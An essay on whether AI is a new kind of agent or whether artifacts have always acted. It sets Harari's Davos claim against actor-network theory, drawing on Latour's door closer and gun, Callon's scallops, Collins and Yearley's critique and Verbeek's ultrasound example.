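# Have Artifacts Always Acted? Actor-Network Theory, Material Agency and the Claim That AI Is a New Kind of Agent

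## The claim that AI is a new kind of agent, and the reply that artifacts have always acted

Since the 1980s, scholars of science and technology have disputed whether only people act or whether things act too, and the dispute now bears on artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent." According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari called AI an agent because it can learn and change by itself and make decisions by itself. The person holding a knife decides whether to cut salad or kill someone with it. Harari compared AI to a knife that makes that decision itself and can invent other knives.

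Harari made the same distinction six months later for the Spanish newspaper *El País*. In *Yuval Noah Harari*, he told Jiménez Barca (2026) that a tool is something its user fully controls, however dangerous it may be. He counts nuclear energy as a tool because it does not decide whether to power a city or destroy it, and a drone weapon run by AI as an agent because it could pick which building to hit. At Davos he also applied the distinction to nonhuman entities that the law already treats as persons, such as rivers in New Zealand, certain gods in India, and corporations in many countries. Human trustees, shareholders or executives made the decisions for these entities, he said, but he expects AI systems to manage bank accounts and file lawsuits without humans making the decisions.

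The claim affects how people judge the dangers of AI. When a knife or a reactor does harm, somebody chose to use it, built it badly or failed to look after it. Societies have long experience of punishing, licensing and training people, and of repairing things. If AI makes decisions of its own, that experience may not apply, and the record of earlier technologies may be a poor guide to what AI will do.

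Forecasters have terms for the problem. Suppose a city plans a bridge and wants to know how likely it is to run over budget. Thirty of the last fifty bridges in the country did. That frequency, 60 per cent, is the base rate, and the fifty bridges are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the estimate comes. Now suppose the new bridge will float, and all five floating bridges among the fifty ran over budget. A forecaster who counts only those five will be almost certain of an overrun, but on much less evidence. This forecaster and one who counts all fifty have both done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about which old bridges resemble the new one in the respects that drive up costs.

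The wide reference class for AI is new machines that changed how people lived and worked, such as looms, steam engines, cars and reactors. The base rate would be the share of them that did lasting damage people could not contain. If Harari is right, most of these machines may not belong in the count. His own comparisons suggest he would use different cases. He spends much of his Davos speech comparing AI systems to immigrants, who may take jobs, change the local culture and keep loyalties abroad. He also cites, as a technological precedent, automated accounts on social media, which he says have functioned as persons for at least a decade. A class of such cases is small, so its base rate would be unreliable.

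There are two ways to resist Harari. One is to deny that AI is an agent. *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), an essay in the journal *Contemporary Aesthetics*, traces much of the current fuss about AI to the idea that a new kind of agent has arrived, and offers an account of AI as a tool, following the philosopher Martin Heidegger. The other is to accept that AI acts but deny that this is new, because artifacts have always acted. This reply draws on science and technology studies.

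### From true and false beliefs to people and things

Science and technology studies (STS) is the study of how people make scientific knowledge and technologies, and how these shape social life. Part of it grew out of a quarrel about how to explain what scientists believe. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) had stressed the role of scientific communities in changes of theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), a younger generation of sociologists went further and held that social factors such as professional interests and political ideologies determine scientific judgement. Earlier sociologists had mostly tried to explain only failed science, by pointing to bias or interest, because true theories seemed to need no explanation beyond their truth.

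David Bloor, a leading figure in the Edinburgh school of sociologists, rejected that division of labour in 1976. His rule of symmetry requires the same types of cause to explain true beliefs and false ones. The philosopher Martin Kusch, in *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*, illustrates it with Steven Shapin's study of phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists divided the mind into some 27 to 35 inborn faculties, gave each its own organ in the brain, and believed they could judge the size of the organs from the skull. They were wrong about skulls, but they were also the first to recognise that the brain's grey and white matter have distinct functions. Shapin explained the appeal of the whole doctrine, including the parts that were right, partly by the interests of a rising middle class, for whom a longer list of faculties than the traditional six made a greater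 variety of professions look natural.

Bloor's symmetry leaves physical things in an odd position, as his treatment of a dispute between two physicists shows. Robert Millikan believed that the electron carried the smallest unit of charge, while Felix Ehrenhaft thought he had found smaller charges. Bloor granted that electrons helped cause Millikan's belief. But they also helped cause Ehrenhaft's disbelief, and a cause that two people share cannot explain why they differ. In that sense, Bloor wrote, the electron "drops out of the story". Kusch also reports a counterexample from the philosopher Tim Lewens, in which Jim walks into a cave and meets Bigfoot while John sleeps outside. Any explanation of why only Jim believes that Bigfoot is in the cave has to mention Bigfoot.

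Michel Callon, a sociologist at the École des Mines in Paris, objected that sociologists of science treated every scientific claim about nature as open to dispute, but then explained the outcome by classes, norms or interests as if nobody disputed those. In *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986), he pointed out that sociologists disagree about classes and norms as endlessly as the scientists they study disagree about their own subject, so explanations based on society are no more secure than explanations based on nature.

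Callon's remedy was what he called generalised symmetry. Whereas Bloor's rule applies to the causes of beliefs, Callon's requires the observer to describe everything in a controversy, whether natural, technical or social, in a single vocabulary. Under a companion principle, the observer must also give up any boundary drawn in advance between natural and social events. Callon studied marine biologists, fishermen and scallops in a Breton bay. In a note he warned readers against seeing anthropomorphism in his account. It did not matter for his purposes whether the reasons for the scallops' conduct lay in their genes or in a divine plan. He concluded "They therefore act" because the biologists took the scallops to attach themselves to collectors, just as they took the fishermen to follow their short-term economic interests.

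Callon left the choice of vocabulary to the observer, and he called the account he gave in his own vocabulary no more and no less valid than any other. Generalised symmetry is thus primarily a rule of method, and whether it also tells us what scallops are is a further question. It became a principle of actor-network theory (ANT), the approach of Callon, Bruno Latour, John Law and Madeleine Akrich, which explains events by tracing links among people and things. Roughly speaking, anything that makes a difference to what happens counts as an actor in ANT.

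### The reply as an argument

Applied to Harari's claim, the idea gives an argument in three lines:

1. All artifacts act.
2. So acting is nothing new in AI.
3. So the history of technology remains a fair guide to AI.

Line 1 comes from ANT, but line 3 does not. Callon's paper is about power and scientific controversy, and he proposes no method for forecasting what a technology will do. On line 3, the right place to start is whatever rate of disaster the history of technology contains. This does not mean that AI is safe, since that history includes disasters. The argument works as a rebuttal. Someone proposed to take AI out of the ordinary reference class because it acts, and the reply is that everything else in the class acts too.

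Parts of this reasoning appear in recent work on AI. *Reassembling Agency*, an article in the Swedish journal *Sociologisk Forskning*, accepts that an AI-driven laboratory organises the scope for human judgement differently, but denies that this is a new configuration of agency in knowledge production. It argues that the changes build on statistical practices dating back to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence* uses ANT to argue against the view that machines have become independent of their makers, which is close to Harari's view.

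Other writers start from the same theory but argue that AI has changed something. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) uses ANT to justify treating AI agents as part of social life, then argues that these agents are now autonomous enough to warrant new scholarly attention. When several of them interact and feed their outputs to one another, a harmful result may depend on the whole arrangement of people and machines, so human programming or intent alone would not explain it.

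### Three things that "acts" can mean

Both sides rely on the verb "act", which has more than one meaning, so whether AI systems have agency depends on the definition used. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) takes it as clear that systems which generate text and images lack agency, if agency means consciously forming goals and weighing the means to them. On Latour's conception, where agency is spread across networks of people and things, the same systems have a share in it.

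To act may mean only to make a difference to an outcome. This is thin agency, and it doesn't require a goal. For example, a high kerb can stop a wheelchair and force its user to go round by the next corner, even though the kerb isn't trying to do anything.

To act may also mean to pursue a goal. Behaviour is goal-directed in this sense if it tends towards one outcome by different routes as conditions change. A sat-nav set for the railway station gives new directions when the driver misses a turn, and again when roadworks block the next street. The destination best explains what all these directions have in common. The definition applies even though the driver chose the destination.

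Adapting means changing how one acts when the effects of acting change. A dog begs at the table because the family feeds it scraps. If the family stops, after some weeks the dog begs less or starts begging from visitors. An ordinary sat-nav doesn't adapt. It works out its thousandth route by the same procedure as its first, however often its drivers have ignored the advice. So a thing can pursue a goal without adapting. The dog does both, and it also makes a difference in the way the kerb does.

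Sociologists have sorted agency along similar lines before. *Extended Creativity* (2025) describes three levels proposed by Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer. Causal agency is having effects, contingent agency is responding to context and choosing among alternatives, and intentional agency is acting with purpose or reflection. Observers often attribute this last kind to a thing rather than find it there. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer wanted to avoid both reserving agency for humans and treating the agency of people and programs as the same. Their middle level is not quite the same as adapting, though, because the sat-nav chooses among alternative roads without changing how it chooses.

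Definitions written with software in mind also treat goals and adaptation as separate. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) sets four conditions for calling a system "agentic": adaptability, interactivity, autonomy and a condition concerning norms. It also notes that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's model of artificial agents (2004) does not explicitly include goal-directed behaviour, while a rival notion, "minimal agency", does.

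Scholars disagree about how much these distinctions matter. Andreas Malm, who criticizes Latour and others for attributing agency too widely, objects that a meteorite makes a difference to a state of affairs through causal impact, and that agency is only one way of making a difference. Crowley (2022) quotes this objection in *Accidental Agents* but thinks it mostly doesn't apply to the theorists Malm attacks. Two of them, Jane Bennett and William Connolly, do attribute agency to matter, but Connolly distinguishes degrees of it, from the "minimal agency" of simple processes to a "complex agency" that he reserves for humans. On Crowley's reading, a theorist can call many things agents and still say how they differ.

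The two grounds Harari gave at Davos fit this vocabulary fairly well. Learning and changing by itself is adapting, and making decisions by itself is closer to pursuing a goal, or at least to choosing among alternatives. Callon's scallops act in a sense that leaves open why they behave as they do. Line 1 of the reply is easiest to grant in the thinnest sense of acting, in which kerbs act too. Whether line 3 still follows depends on which kind of acting makes a technology dangerous in ways that earlier ones were not.

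## Latour and Callon: whatever makes a difference is an actor

The best-known argument that things act comes from *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour, 1992) and concerns a broken door closer. One freezing February day, a handwritten notice hung on the entrance to La Halle aux Cuirs, a building in Paris where a group of historians of science worked. It read, "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed." A *groom*, in French, is an automatic door closer, and this one had broken down. Latour used the notice to argue that sociologists had overlooked much of what holds a society together. They looked for norms and social ties strong enough to make people behave but never found enough of them, and Latour thought that things supplied the rest.

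### The door at La Villette

Latour starts with the hinge. A wall keeps out the cold, but without a door anyone who wanted to come in would have to knock a hole in it, and somebody would then have to fill the hole. He asks his readers to write this work in one column and the gentle push that opens a hinged door in another. The difference between the columns is what the hinge does. To find out what any thing does, he suggests imagining what people or other things would have to do if it were absent. He calls handing over the work "delegation", and in this case the carpenter delegated the work of breaking and rebuilding the wall to the hinge.

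The test measures how much difference a thing makes, whether or not the thing is trying to do anything. A mountain range on a border would also pass, since without it the country might need a larger army.

Even with hinges, people forget to close doors. The management can train every visitor, or it can delegate the task to a porter and have only one person to discipline instead of hundreds. But a porter costs money, the job is dull, and one who has been reliable for two months may still fail on the sixty-second day. A porter also needs supervision every day, whereas a hinge, once installed, needs only a little oil.

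So the management buys a strong spring. It slams the door shut, so visitors have to pass through quickly and keep their distance from the person in front. Regulars learn this, but newcomers get bloody noses. Latour calls the behaviour that a device imposes on its users "prescription", a word he borrows from his colleague Madeleine Akrich. As he puts it, an unskilled door closer presupposes a skilled visitor. A weaker spring would spare people's noses but leave the door ajar.

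The hydraulic closer does better. Its piston takes up energy from whoever pushes the door open and releases it slowly, so that the door shuts firmly without hitting anyone. But it also has prescriptions. The one on Latour's family house needed an able-bodied push, and neither his small nephews nor his grandmother could get in unaided. Closers of this kind also hinder furniture removers and people carrying parcels. Nobody decided to keep the grandmother out, and the manufacturer may never have considered people like her. This is the most persuasive part of the example, because the device affects people in ways that are hard to trace to anyone's wishes.

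Latour also defends the notice's joke that the door closer is "on strike". Sociologists would say the joke projects a human trait onto a machine. He replies that the closer is already anthropomorphic in three ways: people made it, it stands in for a person, and it shapes what people do. He doubts that sociologists can say in advance where real delegation ends and mere projection begins. The editors who later reprinted Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses?* cautioned that, on their reading, actor-network theorists do not claim that machines think as people do or decide how they will act, only that the behaviour of machines often plays a comparable role. The door closer is therefore not a precedent for the kind of agent Harari described when he compared AI to a knife that decides.

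### Devices that enforce a rule

Latour opens the same paper with his car. He wants to drive without his seat belt, but a flashing red light and an alarm make him give in after twenty seconds. Engineers could also wire the ignition to a sensor in the belt. Latour imagines having his mechanics disconnect the sensor and the engineers responding with a belt that wraps itself round the driver when the door closes. To a policeman, an obedient driver and a driver trapped by the belt look the same. Latour concludes that the morality lies in the whole arrangement of driver, car, engineers and police.

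Latour calls the rule that the arrangement enforces ("if a car is moving, the driver has a belt on") a program of action, and the driver's attempts to get round it an antiprogram. He says that looking at the mechanism alone is like watching only half the court during a tennis match. Each odd feature of the belt is a response to something somebody else does. The belt must hold firm in a crash but let the driver reach the radio, and it must buckle and unbuckle quickly.

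The tennis comparison is a good one, but the engineers play the return strokes. When the driver learns to cheat, the belt stays the same, and the engineers notice and design another. The arrangement as a whole adapts because there are people in it.

Another of Latour's examples comes closer to a machine that responds on its own. On a motorway he slowed down for a man in a yellow suit who was waving a red flag, and saw as he passed that the man was a machine. He remarks that road engineers could have made the figure more lifelike by giving it electronic eyes, so that it waved only when a car approached, by making it wave faster when drivers did not obey, or by giving it a mask of Margaret Thatcher. They could also have used something less human, such as a bare flag, a sign, or a speed bump, which the French call a *gendarme couché*, a policeman lying down. Latour is interested in how engineers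 can replace one kind of delegate with another anywhere along this chain.

Latour's options differ in a way that matters for the dispute about AI. The speed bump and the mask have effects, but a figure that waved faster whenever drivers ignored it would also be pursuing a simple goal, since it would vary its behaviour until the traffic slowed. Latour does not mark this difference, and lists the faster waving and the mask together as ways of making a machine more like a person.

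### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

Engineers made belts and door closers for a purpose, so a sceptic can say that their apparent agency belongs to the engineers. This is harder to say of scallops. Callon's rule of describing people and things in one vocabulary came out of his study of scallop farming, which begins at a conference in Brest in 1972. The scallops at Brest had almost gone, and the stock in St Brieuc Bay was shrinking too. Three researchers had seen scallops farmed in Japan, where the larvae attached themselves to collectors hung in the sea, grew there out of reach of predators, and then went onto the seabed for two or three years before the harvest. But the French species was different. The fishermen had only ever seen adults, and nobody knew whether the larvae anchored at all.

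The researchers presented this as everybody's problem. They argued that the larvae had to anchor if the fishermen were to make a living in the long run, other scientists were to gain knowledge, and the scallops were to survive. Callon calls such a question an obligatory passage point because everyone has to go through it, and through the people studying it, to get what they want.

Getting the larvae to anchor took trial and error. The researchers put out lines carrying fine net bags filled with material for the larvae to hold on to. Four of the six lines worked until various disturbances set in. Larvae anchored better in the innermost parts of the bay, where the tidal currents were weakest, and within five metres of the sea floor. Straw and broom made poor supports because they packed too tightly for water to flow through and the scallops grew slowly. Callon describes this work as negotiation,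 and says the researchers' longest and hardest negotiations were with the scallops.

About a hundred larvae anchored, which was enough to persuade the researchers' colleagues that the species anchors. Callon compares counting the larvae to counting votes. The few larvae stood for all the scallops in the bay, just as a few delegates had spoken for all the fishermen.

Neither set of representatives proved reliable. When the researchers repeated the experiment in later years, the collectors stayed empty, and they blamed water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease. The scallops from the first success were growing in a protected area of the seabed. One Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen dredged them up, although the fishermen's representatives had fully supported the restocking plan. Doubts spread to the researchers' colleagues, the director of their laboratory and the organisations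 funding the work.

Callon counts the scallops as actors because the outcome depended on them as much as on anyone else. The researchers needed the larvae, the fishermen and their fellow scientists to establish that larvae anchor, and he calls the three equally important. No one could have said at the start what each of them would do. He is surely right that a history of the project which mentioned only interests and institutions would be a bad one, since it would leave out the empty nets. As with Bigfoot in Lewens's cave, no explanation of what the researchers came to believe can omit the larvae.

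Callon calls both failures dissidence, but by his own account the researchers responded to them differently. They altered the collectors for the larvae and began a large campaign to educate the fishermen. The shared vocabulary shows that in both cases those represented did not follow their representatives. To choose a remedy, the researchers also had to know which of the dissidents could understand an explanation.

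### The gun and the gunman

In Harari's example, the person holding the knife chooses between salad and murder. Latour attacked this picture of tools in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope* (1999). His example is a pair of American slogans. Campaigners for gun control say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) answers that people kill people. On the first view, which he calls materialist, the gun in her hand turns a good citizen into a criminal. On the second, the gun is a neutral carrier of its owner's will, and it only makes a killing that would have happened anyway more efficient.

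Latour admits that he has caricatured both sides. No campaigner thinks that guns fire themselves, and the NRA has to grant that a gun adds something, if only speed. He objects that each side treats the character of the gun or of its owner as fixed and uses it to explain the outcome.

Latour instead tells the story in steps. A man is angry and wants revenge but isn't strong enough to take it, so he makes a detour and picks up a gun. There are then three possibilities. He may return to his original goal, in which case the gun was only a tool. The gun's own script may take over, as the materialists fear. Or a new goal may appear that neither the man nor the gun had before, which Latour thinks is the most common case. For example, the man wanted only to injure someone, but now that he holds a gun he wants to kill.

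Latour calls such a shift in goals translation. The actor in the story is then the man and the gun together, a "citizen-gun". The gun has also changed, because it was lying in a drawer and is now aimed at someone. Latour concludes that the man and the gun must share responsibility for what they do together.

Latour extends the point to action in general. When a chimpanzee sharpens a stick and uses it to get a banana, the chimpanzee and the stick reach the banana together. "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies," he writes, because flying takes runways, fuel and crews as well as planes. He also includes ticket counters, treating civil and military aviation together. On this account, action is a property of associations, and people assign it to a single member only provisionally.

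This is a stronger objection to Harari than the door closer. Latour describes two opposite myths, one in which tools are neutral and humans control them completely, and another in which technology is autonomous and no human can master it. Harari comes close to accepting the first myth about knives and the second about AI when he contrasts tools with agents. If Latour is right, people never had the complete control over their tools that AI is supposed to end.

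Whether holding a weapon changes what people want is a question for psychologists, and Latour offers a vignette rather than data. He also blurs the distinction between goals and functions at an important point in his argument. He writes that agents may be human or nonhuman, and that each can have goals, "or functions, as engineers prefer to say". The function of a gun is to fire. If the shot misses, the man may well try something else, but the gun will not. Andrew Pickering, who also studied laboratory machines, had already argued that things have agency but that goals should be reserved for people.

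### What counts as an actor

In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour (2005) generalized from the examples and defined an actor as "any thing that does modify a state of affairs by making a difference". He calls it an actant if it does not yet have a figure, meaning a name, face or other definite shape in the story. The word comes from the study of narrative, where A. J. Greimas used it for six basic roles (Critical Posthumanism, 2018). In practice, writers on ANT use "actant" for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to the situation they describe.

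Something qualifies as an actor if it makes a difference to what some other agent does, and if there is a trial, some test or event, in which an observer could detect that difference. Latour invites anyone who doubts that objects qualify to hit a nail with and without a hammer, or to run a company with and without bookkeeping. For him, an agency that changes nothing and leaves no trace is not an agency, and he applies this standard just as strictly to the hidden "social forces" of other sociologists.

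A thing can make a difference without fully causing an action. The basket doesn't make anyone go shopping. Latour sees many possible roles between full causation and none: a thing may allow, encourage, suggest, influence, block or forbid. People do not act alone in his account either. He takes the word "actor" back to the theatre, where the playwright, the lighting, the other players and the audience all contribute to what one person does on stage.

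Latour wants so wide a definition because he thinks objects help explain why inequality lasts. Sociologists attribute lasting inequality to the power of society, but Latour thinks face-to-face relations are far too weak to produce it. His evidence is the primatologist Shirley Strum's work on baboons. Strum found no dominance hierarchy among the males she watched. The animals had to maintain their relations through constant grooming, alliances and exchanges of favours, because they had little else to maintain them with. Human beings also have walls, locks, files and price tags, which keep working while everyone is asleep. A shepherd with a dog must watch the flock, but once she puts up barbed wire she can go home, and the sheep stay in place more reliably than before. Latour argues that things are useful in this way because they work differently from social ties. If they were as weak as the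 ties they reinforce, adding them would achieve nothing.

The book also distinguishes two ways a thing can take part. An intermediary passes on force or meaning unchanged, so its output can be predicted from its input. A mediator alters what it carries, so its input is a poor guide to its output. Silk and nylon, for example, are intermediaries if they merely signal a class difference that would exist without them, but mediators if their feel and sheen help to create that difference. Nothing belongs permanently to either group. A working computer is an intermediary, however complicated inside, and becomes a mediator when it crashes. Harari's fully controlled tool would be a perfect intermediary, which Latour regards as a rare exception that somebody has to work to maintain.

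A mediator can therefore be unpredictable without pursuing anything. The crashed computer surprises its owner, but it has no plan.

Things that work well also go unnoticed, and Latour thinks this is one reason sociologists have missed them. He suggests looking for them in workshops and laboratories where people are still designing them, among users who don't yet know how they work, in archives, and above all in accidents. The notice on the door at La Villette is an example of the last, since nobody had to think about the closer until it broke.

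### Four ways in which nonhumans act

Latour and his colleagues made these claims over some decades and in many tones. In *Actor–Network Theory and methodology*, Sayes (2013) examines a wide range of their statements to establish what they mean by saying that nonhumans have agency. David Banks's review of the article for The Society Pages quotes the four senses that Sayes found.

| What the nonhuman does | An example |
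|---|---|
| Serves as a condition for human society, by making relations last | The barbed wire that replaces the shepherd |
| Mediates, changing other actors and changing with them | The gun in the angry man's hand |
| Belongs to a moral or political association | The seat belt that makes a driver obey the law |
| Gathers actors from different times and places | A road whose planner is dead but still affects people's journeys to work |

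None of Sayes's four senses of nonhuman agency requires a nonhuman to want anything. Sayes says explicitly that the moral sense gives things no morals or will of their own. The claim is only that something besides reasons, norms and legal penalties also governs moral choice. He calls what the four senses share a "minimal conception of agency", under which every entity that makes or promotes a difference in another entity or in a network has agency. This thin agency leaves aside intention, subjectivity and free will.

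Sayes advocates ANT with reservations. In his exchange with Banks, he points to a passage in his article where he says that ANT makes it impossible to ask which individuals and groups should answer for our moral and political associations. In the gun example, an account that shares responsibility among all the actants may describe a shooting well but be of little use to a court.

### A rule of method or a claim about what exists

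Researchers can follow the instruction to describe people and things in the same terms without accepting the much bolder claim that the two do not actually differ in kind. Frederik Vejlin, who did fieldwork in Japanese robotics laboratories, describes a long dispute over this point. Critics charge ANT with flattening or erasing the differences between humans and nonhumans, while its defenders reply that symmetry is the starting point of an inquiry, not its conclusion.

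The defenders can cite good textual evidence. Callon states his principles as rules for the observer. Latour insists in 2005 that ANT is not "some absurd 'symmetry between humans and non-humans'". Being symmetric, he explains, means not imposing in advance a false asymmetry between intentional human action and a material world of causes. "Non-human" does not name a domain of reality, and he adds in a note that readers should look for no further meaning in the term. In another note he accepts psychologists' finding that two-month-old babies already tell intentional movements from unintentional ones. "But a difference is not a divide," he writes, since a child can know that people are unlike billiard balls and still follow both through one story. By then he had largely given up the word "symmetry", because readers took it to mean that nature and society were two halves to be kept in balance.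 He and Callon had already defended themselves in 1992 against critics who thought that they attributed too much to things.

John Law, another founder of the approach, called it a family of "tools, sensibilities and methods of analysis" (quoted in *What has become of critique*). Sayes also treats it primarily as a method, and Latour seems to have liked Sayes's article. *A useful clarification about non-humans and ANT* (2014), a post on Latour's website, calls it "very balanced".

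Other texts are hard to read as advice to researchers. The abstract of a 1994 article on Bruno Latour's website denies that humans or techniques exist in any sense, and replaces them with the exchange of properties between them. The chapter on the gun says that essence is existence and existence is action, and that action belongs to associations, not to humans. These are claims about what exists, and readers have taken them that way. *Working with Substance* presents ANT as a theory in which entities have no inherent qualities and are effects of their networks. In his encyclopaedia entry *Actor-network theory*, Dave Elder-Vass denies that ANT is a research method or a methodology and classes it with broadly philosophical approaches to social science. Jane Bennett, in *Vibrant Matter*, adopted the word "actant" for a theory of matter itself. She notes that Latour strategically leaves out what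 people usually think distinctive of humans, and says that she will do the same, "at least for a while and up to a point".

Both readings have support, partly from different periods of Latour's work. His statements of the 1990s are more metaphysical. In 2005 he was more careful, though he still described his work as an inquiry into the metaphysics of the people he studied. The method reading is easier to defend but less useful to someone who wants to show that AI is nothing new. A researcher who follows the rule doesn't decide how an AI system differs from a door closer until she has traced what each does, and she may then find that they differ a great deal. Sayes adds that ANT's own rules prevent it from giving a general account of how humans, nonhumans and their associations have changed over time.

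The bolder reading helps less than it might seem to. It makes acting a feature of every association, old or new, so on that reading neither a door closer nor an AI system is an agent by itself. And if the gunman is a fair example, a new combination of people and things can acquire goals that none of its members had before, which is a reason to examine each new combination rather than assume it will behave like the last.

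## The objection that only people act, and the answers to it

The best-known attack on treating things as actors is *Epistemological chicken*, by the British sociologists of science Collins and Yearley (1992). It compares their field to a game in which players run across a road in front of traffic and the last to cross wins. Collins and Yearley thought scholars of science were competing in a similar way over who could doubt the most. One group doubted that nature settles scientific disputes, a bolder group doubted its own accounts as well, and now Callon and Latour doubted the boundary between people and things.

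Harry Collins had made his name in the first of these groups, studying physicists who disagreed about whether a detector had picked up gravitational waves. He held that sociologists must treat the natural world "as though it did not affect our perception of it", a phrase that *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes. His explanation of the dispute therefore leaves out the waves, as Bloor's left out the electron, and relies only on people.

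### The dilemma about speaking for things

Collins and Yearley asked how Callon could know what the scallops did. If he was reporting what marine biologists said about them, he was studying biologists, as sociologists of science had always done, and calling the scallops actors added nothing. If he was describing the scallops on his own authority, he needed a marine biologist's expertise, and readers have no reason to trust a sociologist about larvae over the people who study them.

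Collins and Yearley argued that the method looked radical but had conservative results. If the behaviour of scallops helps to explain how a controversy ended, and scientists are the authorities on scallops, then scientists regain the final authority that sociologists had spent twenty years taking from them. Collins and Yearley also wondered what a fully symmetrical story would be like. The scallops might recruit the researchers to protect them from the fishermen, though it is hard to see how anyone could write that except as a fable.

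The dilemma is strong for scallops but weaker for doors, because people can tell without an engineer that a door has shut or that a child can't push it open. Collins and Yearley could answer that such knowledge is commonplace and that Latour had only put it into unusual words. That may be so, but Latour's complaint was that sociologists left such commonplace facts out of their explanations.

The same dilemma might be raised about people, since a sociologist who writes about fishermen either repeats what they say or claims to know better. Collins and Yearley can answer this with their distinction between purposeful action and mere behaviour. A man who raises his hand at an auction and a man who stretches may make the same movement, but only the first has made a bid. Different movements can also be the same action, as when a customer pays with a coin, a card or a nod to the barman who keeps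 her tab. To know which action someone has performed, an observer has to share that person's way of life or learn it. Sociologists can learn the fishermen's way of life from them, but on this view scallops and door closers only behave, so they have no way of life to learn.

The distinction also explains why a door closer can replace a porter. Shutting a door takes much the same movement every time, so a machine that reproduces the movement is usually adequate. It works less well at a funeral, when a porter would hold the door open for the coffin.

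Collins (2010) later extended the argument to laboratory equipment in *Humans not Instruments*. He maintains that instruments are not the equals of people in making scientific knowledge, and that even simple acts such as doing a calculation or accepting a reading show this. A thermometer may show 40 degrees, for example, but a nurse has to judge whether the patient has a fever or has just drunk hot tea. For Collins, the key difference is that only people are embedded in language communities, where knowledge is made.

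That last claim was close to obvious in 2010, but language models have made it harder to defend, since they learn from a vast amount of human writing and converse in ordinary language. Someone who shares Collins's view can still argue that the models don't belong to a community whose members correct each other and hold each other to what they have said.

The historian Simon Schaffer had made a related charge a year before Collins and Yearley. Reviewing Latour's book on Louis Pasteur, in which microbes appear among Pasteur's allies, he accused Latour of hylozoism, the old doctrine that matter is alive. He thought Latour attributed purpose, will and life to inanimate matter, and human interests to things that aren't human. He also worried that a historian who says the microbes took Pasteur's side could easily pass over how Pasteur persuaded people that his experiments showed what he said they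 showed, while rivals disputed it.

### Callon and Latour's reply

The reply appeared in the same volume. According to its abstract, Callon and Latour (1992), in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, answer the accusation that their papers on scallops and door closers brought back naturalism and technical determinism, that is, the ideas that nature settles scientific disputes and that technology shapes society by its own logic. (Collins taught at Bath.)

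They illustrate their answer with a diagram. They say that Collins and Yearley place every position on a single line from nature to society. Someone who explains a dispute by the facts is at the nature end, and someone who explains it by interests and negotiation is at the society end. On such a line, any step away from society is a step towards nature, so an author who mentions what scallops did must be moving back towards the scientists' view.

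Callon and Latour add a second axis, at right angles to the first, that runs from the unsettled to the stable. The anchoring of the Breton larvae, for example, began at the unsettled end. It becomes clear what belongs to nature and what to society only after a good deal of work. Callon and Latour therefore want to explain both ends of the first axis by what happens along the second. They also think that Collins and Yearley concede too much to scientists, because anyone who leaves things entirely to the experts has accepted the experts' division of the world.

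In response to Schaffer's charge, they deny that they extend intention to things or reduce people to mechanisms. They only want to be free to describe either one in words usually reserved for the other. They add: "We do not deny differences; we refuse to consider them a priori."

Callon and Latour's rule leaves room to discover later that some artifacts pursue goals and others don't, which matters a great deal for the dispute about AI. Suppose an observer in a warehouse records a spring-loaded gate and a delivery robot as actors because both hold up the staff. When pallets block the robot's usual aisle, it goes round by the loading bay and reaches the same shelf. The gate, when blocked by a pallet, presses against it until somebody moves the pallet. The observer can then conclude, consistently with the rule, that the robot pursues a goal and the gate doesn't.

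But the rule doesn't require her to look for this difference, and their free use of words could make the difference hard to record. If she has already written that the gate "wants" the staff to slow down, she can no longer use that word to mark what is special about the robot.

The diagram raises a further difficulty because it puts differences between people and things at the end of the second axis, once matters have become stable. This leaves it unclear whether the observer found the robot's goal or helped to settle that it has one. Callon and Latour could answer that the robot took part in settling it, as the larvae did when they left the collectors empty, and that people can't decide such matters as they please. This answer is reasonable, but it implies that the robot was already disposed to find another route before anyone blocked the aisle. It is therefore more convincing as advice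 about when to draw distinctions than as a theory of where they come from.

Collins and Yearley's dilemma also applies here. The robot may have computed a new route, or it may have followed a detour that an engineer had stored for this case. To find out which, the observer has to ask the engineers or do some engineering herself by running tests. I think the dilemma is less damaging than Collins and Yearley supposed, since sociologists can learn to run tests, but it means that describing machines well takes technical skill as well as an even-handed vocabulary.

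The exchange persuaded neither side. Andrew Pickering, who edited the volume, thought sociologists could avoid the dilemma by watching how scientists and machines respond to one another over time. Collins remained hostile to actor-network theory. In an interview a quarter of a century later, *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), he blamed the theory's popularity for the field's intellectual decline.

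### Ultrasound and shared moral agency

Philosophers of technology have had a parallel dispute about moral agency. ANT doesn't settle it because, as *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology* points out, something can be an actant without being autonomous in the sense moral philosophers require. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek nevertheless argues that people and artifacts share moral agency. According to *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* (Arzroomchilar and Novotný, 2018), he criticises traditional ethics for treating artifacts as passive instruments whose moral relevance depends entirely on people.

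Verbeek's main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan makes the foetus visible and presents it as a possible patient and as a person with a moral status. Once a scan can reveal a serious condition before birth, parents have to decide whether to look for one, and perhaps whether to continue the pregnancy. Refusing the scan is also a decision. Verbeek concludes that the moral choice belongs to neither the parents nor the machine alone, because without the machine the parents would have faced a different choice or none.

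Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, reconstruct his position as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Artifacts actively help to shape how people perceive, act and live.
2. People and technologies no longer exist separately.
3. Technologies have an intentionality, a direction in which they steer their users.
4. So people and artifacts share moral agency.

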